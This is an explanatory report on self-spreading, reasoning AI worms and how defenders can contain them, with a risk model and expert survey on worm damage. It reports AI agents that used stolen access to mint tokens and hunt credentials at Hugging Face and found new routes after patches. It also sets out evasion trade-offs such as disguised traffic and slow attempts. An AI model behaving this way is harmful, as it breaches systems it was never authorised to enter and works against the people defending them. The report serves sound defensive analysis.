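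Fresh authorisation, part of an approach called zero trust, means checking identity and permission for every request instead of trusting a machine because it is already inside the network. At Hugging Face, an agent used stolen access to create tokens that let it propose changes to the company's code. Matsuoka reports that it then tried to use the automatic build system to look for more credentials, but the company's rules on what that system could run blocked the attempt. The agent's tokens were valid, so checking identity alone would not have stopped it. An agent could still get past such checks by exploiting a flaw in the software that performs them, or by taking over a session that a person has already approved.

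Memory-safe code prevents some flaws from occurring. The Slammer worm of 2003 exploited a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the space reserved for data and overwrites the memory next to it. An attacker can use this to make the program run new instructions. Languages such as Java and Rust normally prevent such writes, so Slammer could not have infected a program written in one of them.

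If software were memory-safe, an agent that can switch routes would look for other weaknesses. In the AI Cyber Challenge final, 23 of the 63 planted flaws were in Java programs, which are already memory-safe. Memory safety would not have stopped the intrusion at Hugging Face either. According to Matsuoka, one weakness there let a dataset pull in a server's local files, and another made the server treat text in a template as code. Memory safety also doesn't protect against weak passwords, which gave access to several of the Toronto hosts, and rewriting old software in memory-safe languages takes years.

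### Noticing and isolating infections

An agent that writes new attack code for each target gives antivirus software no fixed pattern to look for, but its behaviour may be more consistent than its code. Copies of the Toronto worm made regular connections on unusual network ports, added new login keys automatically, and tried the same stolen passwords on one machine after another. Guan and colleagues suggest monitoring for these traces, but warn that a future worm that applied its reasoning to evasion might not leave them.

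It is unclear how often defenders would catch such an agent. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, and the institute plans to test models on defended networks. In TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*, the security executive Trevor Horwitz argues that spreading is harder on real company networks than in a laboratory because real networks are messy. The causes he lists include security tools, which would help defenders, but also old systems and partial visibility, which would help an intruder go unnoticed. Matsuoka notes that after Anthropic's models broke into organisations' systems, two of the organisations Anthropic contacted had not detected the activity.

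Once defenders notice an infection, they can isolate the machine before they know how the agent got in. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) simulated how quickly defenders would have to act against a worm like Code Red. In the simulation of 360,000 vulnerable machines, each infected machine tried ten random addresses a second, so it found a vulnerable one about every 20 minutes. When every network blocked each infected machine within 20 minutes, the worm reached no more than 1% of the vulnerable machines in a day.

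Filtering by content gave defenders about two hours to respond. Once they had a pattern that identified the worm's traffic, they could block every copy, including those on machines nobody yet knew were infected. Moore and colleagues point out that this advantage disappears if a worm changes so much that each infected host needs its own pattern. An agent that composes a different attack for each target could have the same effect, leaving defenders to block machines one at a time. If it spread as fast as the worm, they would have 20 minutes to respond instead of two hours.

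Isolation also does harm when defenders use it too freely, as some uninfected hospitals did during WannaCry. An agent that produced many false alarms, deliberately or not, could make staff reluctant to disconnect machines.

Revoking a stolen credential lowers s because it closes a route into every machine that accepts that credential. Isolating the machine it was stolen from does not cancel it. Copies of the Toronto worm shared the passwords they found, so isolating one machine would not have stopped the other copies from using them. An agent can weaken revocation by using a stolen credential to create new ones, as OpenAI's agents did, so defenders have to trace and cancel those too. They also have to coordinate revocation with cleaning, because surviving copies can reinfect repaired machines.

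### Ten minutes or several days

Slammer spread too fast for any of these responses. It appeared on 25 January 2003 and exploited a flaw in database software that Microsoft had already released a patch for. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) reports that infections doubled every 8.5 seconds and reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) explain in *Slammer Worm Dissection* that the worm was fast because it was simple. It was 376 bytes long and fitted in a single packet, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its internet connection allowed, without waiting for replies. The researchers observed one machine sending 26,000 copies a second. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines. It carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic overloaded networks, disrupted cash machines and led airlines to cancel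 flights.

Many networks began blocking Slammer within an hour, which was easy because the worm used a port that carried little important traffic. The filters relieved the congestion but did nothing to limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every vulnerable machine. *Slammer Worm Dissection* concludes that only automatic defences could respond to a worm this fast.

The model gives a rough time limit for isolation. R is below 1 if defenders isolate infected machines before they infect an average of one other machine each.

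| Program | Observed or simulated pace | Time to isolate each machine |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer | Infections doubled every 8.5 seconds | About 12 seconds |
| Code Red, as simulated | Each machine found a victim about every 20 minutes | About 20 minutes |
| Toronto worm | All copies together added a host about every 7 hours | 7 hours or more |

The last row is an average over the five days the Toronto worm took to reach half of its network with the computing power the researchers gave it. At that pace, a person could investigate an alarm before disconnecting a machine. An agent also gives a monitoring system more to detect for each machine it attacks. Slammer sent one packet, whereas the agent had to explore the target, try something, read the result and often start again.

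Faster models would reduce this advantage, because much of the delay comes from the hundreds of model calls that each target requires. If nothing else slowed the worm down, calls ten times faster would cut seven hours to about 45 minutes, and calls a hundred times faster would cut it to about four minutes. A more accurate model would also waste fewer attempts. Instead of finishing sooner, the agent could use the extra speed to reason longer about difficult targets. The results in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* suggest that this would improve its success rate.

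The agent would still have to wait for slow machines to respond, for software to install and, if it carried its own model, for a very large file to transfer. It might also choose to go slowly, since rapid attempts are easier to notice.

An agent could avoid much of the reasoning by working out how to enter one machine, then having its copies repeat the same steps on every similar machine they found. During such a burst it might spread almost as fast as a conventional worm. But it would also be as predictable as one, because every copy would exploit the same flaw and send similar traffic. Defenders could patch the flaw or filter the traffic. The agent would therefore have to give up some variety to gain speed, but it could work out a new attack between bursts, so an automatic filter would have to stop each burst before it had run its course.

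Automatic filters would also have to cover nearly every path. In Moore and colleagues' quarantine simulations, a worm ten times as fast as Code Red still reached 18% of vulnerable machines when the 100 best-connected internet providers filtered it. The worm spread through the few paths those providers did not cover, no matter how quickly they reacted.

### Cutting off the model

Slammer ran on any machine it could infect, but an adaptive agent also needs access to a language model. If the model runs on a company's servers, the company can close the account, as Google did with PROMPTFLUX. That would stop every copy using the account from reasoning about new targets, which would sharply lower *a* without anyone having to find the infected machines. But the company first has to recognise the activity. If the worm collected other people's access keys as it spread, the company would have to keep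 finding and cancelling them.

No company can switch off an open-weight model running on captured machines. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that these models have safeguards that are easy to bypass and that, in AISI's analysis, they trail the best closed models in cyber capabilities by four to seven months. If that lag holds, a company's ability to cut off its newest model would help defenders for only months, until attackers had an open model of similar skill. It would probably take longer for such a model to fit on one captured machine, because GLM-5.2, one of the open models in the comparison, takes up more than a terabyte.

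Hardware is a stricter limit. The Toronto worm's model ran on a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, about 200 million times the size of the Slammer worm. Guan and colleagues say that disabling any subset of the infected machines would not neutralise their worm, but that can't be true if the subset includes every machine running the model. If an office has only a few machines with suitable processors, defenders could check or isolate them all much sooner than they could inspect every laptop, printer and camera.

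The worm could still use a model outside the office. In Guan and colleagues' scenario, the first copy inside the company relies on GPU machines that the worm captured earlier on other networks. A firewall that blocked unapproved outgoing connections could cut the copy off from those machines. Defenders could also look for devices making connections that their normal work doesn't require, such as a printer exchanging long messages with a GPU server. An agent might disguise those messages as ordinary traffic or send them through a machine that would normally contact the server.

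This weakness will matter less if small models improve or ordinary machines get better processors. Anthropic's experiment with television boxes showed that cheap devices can already run a model together, but far too slowly for the way the Toronto worm works. With such hardware, an agent would have to choose between a weak model that can run almost anywhere and a strong one that depends on a few valuable machines.

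### Defenders adapt too

An agent can change its tactics, but defenders can too, and they can use the same models. They also start with information that an intruder has to discover. An organisation can examine its own source code and settings, test its systems without having to hide, and give a model a complete map of the network. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to search a staging version of its own research platform for misconfigurations. The team found and fixed several real problems, including one in its cloud settings that no software patch would have fixed and that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

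Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to search an organisation's own network for weaknesses, and using AI to patch faster. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends using AI to harden systems and improve detection. Futurescot describes the centre's plan for "blue" agents that would detect and contain intrusions at machine speed while "red" agents looked for weaknesses. If such agents worked reliably, defenders could respond in time even to a fast attacker. But the agents would need broad permissions to isolate machines and change settings, and an intruder that took over an agent would gain its permissions.

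Control of the network may be the defenders' most durable advantage, because they can remove a connection between two segments without predicting which flaw an agent would have used to cross it. *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, similarly advises organisations to make sure they can detect and contain malicious activity across their networks as new vulnerabilities continue to appear.

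These advantages belong mainly to organisations that know what they own and have staff to manage it. An old router may have nobody looking after it, and the owner of an infected television box may see no reason to disconnect it.

Internet providers could quarantine infected computers, then clean and update them before letting them rejoin the wider internet, as Microsoft's Scott Charney proposed in a plan discussed in Schneier's *Internet Quarantines* (2010). Moore and colleagues' simulations support acting through providers. Code Red reached less than 5% of vulnerable machines when the 40 best-connected providers filtered its traffic within two hours, but more than 25% when 75% of customer networks did the filtering instead. These results are for a worm with recognisable traffic, though. A provider would often be unable to tell an agent's varied attacks from its customers' ordinary activity,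 and would not see an agent moving between machines inside one company.

AI may widen the gap between well-run and neglected networks. Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns AI will accelerate cyber threats by 2027* reports the National Cyber Security Centre's concern about a growing divide between organisations ready for AI and those vulnerable to it. An agent's slow pace would do little to protect organisations that are slow to patch. After Code Red, it took 16 days to remove the flaw from most affected machines, and thousands were still unpatched after six weeks. The Toronto worm reached half of its test network in five days, so an agent could outpace such slow owners without a faster model.

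## Do specialists see a change of kind or of degree?

Specialists who commented on the Toronto worm disagreed about whether it was something new. Further tests could settle part of the disagreement, but the rest depends on how different a worm has to be to count as new.

### The case for a new kind of threat

Guan and colleagues call their Toronto worm fundamentally new because it both tailored its attacks and copied itself. A conventional worm infects each additional machine at no extra cost to its author, but it attacks every machine in the same way. A skilled intruder can tailor an attack to one organisation, but that takes time, so many small organisations aren't worth the effort. Because a worm like Toronto's would run its model on stolen computing power, TechTarget puts the attacker's marginal cost per infection at zero.

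In Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, Tom Vazdar, a professor of AI and cybersecurity at the Open Institute of Technology, argues that patching can't stop a worm that reasons: "Patch one hole, and it finds another." David Lie, who works at the same university as the Toronto group but was not directly involved in the study, says that earlier worms could only follow their designer's instructions, whereas one powered by AI can learn (Mogensen, 2026, *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns*).

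Both arguments go somewhat beyond the experiment. Nobody patched anything during the Toronto runs, so Vazdar's claim is a prediction. The best evidence for it comes from OpenAI's package server, where agents found new ways through after engineers closed the old ones. The worm learned only in a loose sense. Its model did not change as it spread, but its copies shared passwords and kept track of failed attempts, which is more than WannaCry could do.

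The zero-cost claim is about money. Each target still takes hundreds of model calls, which limits how fast the worm can spread even if the attacker pays nothing for them.

### The case for continuity

Trevor Horwitz of the security company TrustNet told TechTarget that AI worms are an evolution of familiar problems, such as automated malware, poorly divided networks and weak login controls, rather than a new category of risk. Martin Reynolds of the software company Harness says AI gives attackers more speed, scale and adaptability, but that they often use it against the same weaknesses as before. Mike Wilkes of Aikido Security presumes that attackers are already building similar tools, but he still advises relying on "boring controls", including keeping an up-to-date list of every device on the network and removing default passwords.

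The NotPetya worm of June 2017 is good evidence for this view. As Halstead and Righetti describe, Russian attackers first compromised accounting software that 80% of Ukrainian firms used. Inside each firm's network, NotPetya exploited the Windows flaw that WannaCry had used and a second one, both of which the NSA had kept secret. It could still get into patched machines with passwords it had extracted from the memory of infected machines. So even without AI, patching one hole left another open. The difference is that NotPetya's makers had built in both methods, so an analyst could identify both from one copy.

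Commentators on the Palisade experiment made a similar argument. Jeff Watkins, who works for a consultancy, told Live Science that the agents had carried out "fairly standard" intrusion tasks. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, called the result "a worm with a planner attached", although he considered the rate of improvement new. His description is apt, and it is compatible with the view of Guan and colleagues, who consider the planner the new part.

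Horwitz, Wilkes and Reynolds all work for vendors, which could profit from either view. Vendors can sell new products to customers who are alarmed by a change of kind, or reassure customers that their existing products still work because the change is only one of degree. Wilkes warned readers not to buy anything advertised as a defence against AI malware, so he at least does not seem to be promoting alarm. Researchers also have an incentive to present their work as new.

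Live Science quotes two university teachers whose conclusions are close to the vendors'. Michael Agee thinks the experiment shows that the approach is possible, but not that it would be reliable against even a minimally defended network. He adds that basic monitoring could detect some of the worm's scanning and repeated attempts to break in. Bob Hutchins calls the claim that the worm could target almost any device "technically correct and emotionally misleading", because malware has for decades threatened any connected device with vulnerable software.

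Hutchins also says the worm's intelligence lies in quickly choosing and ordering attacks on known vulnerabilities, not in discovering new ones. That is largely true of the Toronto worm, but not of adaptive agents in general. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had found several previously unknown flaws.

### Facts and definitions

| Point in dispute | Type of dispute | What would help to settle it |
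|---|---|---|
| Would the worm spread on a defended network? | Factual | Repeat the Toronto experiment with patched machines, monitoring and people who respond to alarms |
| Would it find another way in after a patch? | Factual | Close its most common route halfway through a run |
| Are existing controls enough? | Mostly factual | Run the same tests, and measure how many organisations apply the controls properly |
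| Is a worm new if it works out its own attacks on familiar weaknesses? | About the word "new" | Agree on whether mechanism, spread or defence matters most |

Agee and Vazdar disagree about facts. Agee doubts that the worm would get far on a defended network, while Vazdar expects it to get around whatever defenders patch. Hutchins recommends prompt patching, strong passwords and multifactor authentication. This does not contradict Vazdar, since patching can help even if it isn't enough to stop the worm.

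Horwitz and the Toronto researchers differ more in their wording than in their claims. Horwitz does not deny that the worm works out its attacks after release, which makes it new by the test of mechanism. Guan and colleagues recommend dividing networks and monitoring behaviour, which Horwitz's profession already does, so much of the response is familiar by the test of defence. Neither side has evidence from a defended network about how an outbreak would develop, which the test of population behaviour requires.

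Horwitz also says that AI-powered threats make weak execution of existing controls "more expensive". This is a claim about degree, but it could matter a great deal. A forgotten printer with a default password may be harmless for years if nobody attacks it. A worm that examines every device would be more likely to exploit it.

### A worm with no AI inside

Horwitz and Watkins both think it more likely, in the near term, that people will use AI to speed up familiar attacks than that AI worms will spread on their own. Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, estimate how much more damage ordinary worms like WannaCry would do if AI helped more people write the exploits. They leave out worms that an agent can rewrite after release.

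They focus on what they call elite exploits, which have four features:

- They work without the victim doing anything.
- They let an attacker run any code on a remote machine.
- They give the attacker an administrator's level of control or higher.
- They work on software that runs on more than 10 million systems.

EternalBlue, the exploit WannaCry used, had all four. Halstead and Righetti argue that obtaining an exploit like this is much harder than building the rest of a destructive worm. NSA analysts reportedly spent nearly a year on EternalBlue. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit, while software for encrypting or wiping a victim's files typically sells for about $1,000.

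The history of worms also fits this explanation. Tom Johansmeyer's dataset lists 17 major worms between 1999 and 2017, 13 of them by 2004. Individuals with modest skills probably wrote many of those. Security then improved. In 2004, for example, Microsoft made automatic updates the default in Windows XP, and the share of users with up-to-date systems rose from 5% to 90%. The only major worms in the dataset after 2008 are WannaCry and NotPetya, and both appeared within three months of the leak of the NSA's exploits.

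In those two cases, North Korea and Russia may instead have had elite exploits of their own but preferred to save them for espionage. They lost less by using the leaked ones, because defenders would soon patch those flaws anyway. Elite exploits were scarce under either explanation.

The rest of the work was not easy, however. Anyone could get the leaked exploits, yet no independent hacker used them to release a comparably damaging worm before most owners had installed the patch. WannaCry's state-backed developers made many coding errors. Many would-be attackers might therefore still be unable to finish a worm with an AI that could only write exploits, though Halstead and Righetti think a model good at exploits would probably also help with the other code.

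### Who could build one, and who would

Halstead and Righetti's risk model divides potential attackers into five groups. For each group, it multiplies the probability that its members could build a destructive worm within a year by the probability that at least one of them would be willing to release it. If the result for group i is pᵢ, then the probability of at least one attack in a year is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

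They estimate that an attack would cause $1 billion to $150 billion in damage. Multiplying that by P gives the expected annual damage from the first major worm. Their median estimates, assuming no further progress in AI, are as follows.

| Group | Could write an elite exploit | Could build the rest of the worm | At least one would release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | 0% | 1% | 99% |
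| Individual professional hackers | 0.1% | 8% | 85% |
| Teams of about 10, such as criminal groups | 6% | 33% | 4% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 33% | 100% | 4% |
| The most capable states | 95% | 100% | 3% |

The groups most likely to release a worm are the least able to build one. Criminal groups have reason to avoid the attention a large outbreak brings. Conficker, for example, spread so widely that its makers reportedly found it too risky to use. States risk harming themselves and their allies, as when NotPetya hit Russian companies.

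Multiplying these medians gives a probability of about 4% a year, nearly all of it from states. If AI raised the professional hackers' chance of writing an elite exploit from 0.1% to 25% and changed nothing else, their contribution would rise from less than 0.01% to 1.7%. If AI also raised their chance of completing the rest of the worm from 8% to 50%, their contribution would be about 11%. The size of the increase therefore depends heavily on whether AI helps with the whole worm or only the exploit.

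It also depends on estimates of willingness that have little evidence behind them. In a survey, the median expert put the probability for criminal groups at 60% and the median skilled forecaster put it at 90%, compared with 4% in the table. Halstead and Righetti say they might have done better to include the number of attackers in each group separately.

### The 2025 survey

Halstead and Righetti ran the survey as a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people and paid participants an average of about $700. Some were experts in cybersecurity or how it relates to AI, while others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts took part in the first round, in July and August 2025. Thirteen superforecasters but only four experts responded to the second, in December 2025 and January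 2026.

Participants in the first round imagined that a study at the end of 2025 had found that a quarter of moderately skilled individual hackers, with access to the best AI models, could produce an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. They also assumed that the models had no safeguards and that anyone could download them. They then estimated the probability that at least one data-damaging worm would cause $10 billion or more in economic damage in 2026.

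The median expert answered 41%, 3.5 times the estimate without further progress in AI. The median superforecaster answered 15%, a threefold increase. Their estimates without further progress must therefore have been about 12% and 5%. For comparison, Halstead and Righetti put only one worm between 2009 and 2025, NotPetya, at around $10 billion, and one such worm in 17 years is about 6% a year.

Participants also estimated the total damage from all such worms in 2026. Under the same assumption about AI, the median expert's estimate rose from $15 billion to $67 billion and the median superforecaster's from $10 billion to $33 billion. Halstead and Righetti consider the starting figures implausible because they are about ten times the historical average. They give more weight to their own risk model, in which the increase is roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

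The threefold increase may be more reliable than the dollar amounts, since someone who overestimates worm damage in general may do so in both scenarios. But the expert median comes from at most eight people, chosen because they were easy to reach, and some had commented on drafts of the report. Participants could not discuss their answers with each other. The survey is therefore better evidence that these specialists considered exploits a bottleneck than of how likely a $10 billion worm is.

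### How the two threats differ

A worm built with AI's help but carrying no AI could spread as fast as any earlier worm. WannaCry's infections doubled about every 1.2 hours before the kill switch took effect. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost $1 billion to $4 billion, but that versions of WannaCry or NotPetya without their built-in limits could have cost around $100 billion in 2017. They think similar damage would be harder to cause today, partly because an attacker would probably have to combine three or four exploits to do what EternalBlue did alone.

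Closing an account with an AI company would not stop such a worm, because its developer would have finished using the model before releasing the worm. Restrictions on AI would have to take effect while the worm was being developed. Participants in the survey compared unrestricted release of a model with two alternatives: keeping it on the company's servers with safeguards, or giving selected defenders a four-month head start before releasing it openly. Median estimates put the risk lower under both alternatives, but participants disagreed widely about how much lower. Some thought four months was too short.

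Patching would still work against such a worm, but defenders might not patch in time if AI let attackers release one new worm after another. Lie told Mogensen that AI's uses for attack and defence are "mirrors of each other", since it can help fix the weaknesses it finds. Halstead and Righetti agree that it helps both sides, but they expect attackers to gain more in the first two weeks to three months after a more capable model's release, while owners are still installing patches. Defenders might start to benefit after six to 12 months, as developers replace old software with versions that AI has checked.

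A very damaging worm may not need an elite exploit, though. Expert reviewers suggested that it could instead combine many weaker exploits, rely on some action by users, or use an agent to change the worm's code after release. Halstead and Righetti say these approaches could become possible before AI can write elite exploits. The Toronto worm, an early version of the agent approach, did not depend on a rare exploit.

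### What 2026 has shown so far

The survey's 41% and 15% estimates describe a scenario that did not come about on schedule. At the end of 2025, models were good at finding flaws but still poor at writing exploits. Most participants had expected the scenario to be years away. Halstead and Righetti give the median expert's date as 2031 or 2032 and the median superforecaster's as 2029 or 2030, with slightly different years in their summary and main text. They now consider those dates conservative given Claude Mythos Preview.

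None of the published Mythos Preview exploits they reviewed had all four elite features. The FreeBSD exploit came closest, but too few machines run FreeBSD. GPT-6 Astra's exploit for a widely deployed database might come closer, depending on how many servers it would work on and how much control it gives.

Expert teams with large computing budgets produced the Mythos Preview results, whereas the survey's scenario was about moderately skilled hackers working alone. Such hackers also can't freely use the model. If open-weight models remained four to seven months behind the best closed ones, an open-weight model with Mythos Preview's April abilities would appear between August and November 2026.

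Halstead and Righetti also looked for elite exploits in Google's records of zero-days that attackers had used. They found about four from 2020 to 2024 and about five in 2025 alone. An AI model did this analysis and nobody outside the project has checked it, so the increase is only suggestive. The known developers were governments, spyware companies and one prize-winning security researcher. If AI were removing the bottleneck, ordinary criminals should start to acquire elite exploits.

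Worm damage in 2026 will be a poor test of the forecast. Even if the experts were right to put the chance of a $10 billion worm at 41% in a world where such AI was widely available, there would still be a 59% chance of a year without one.
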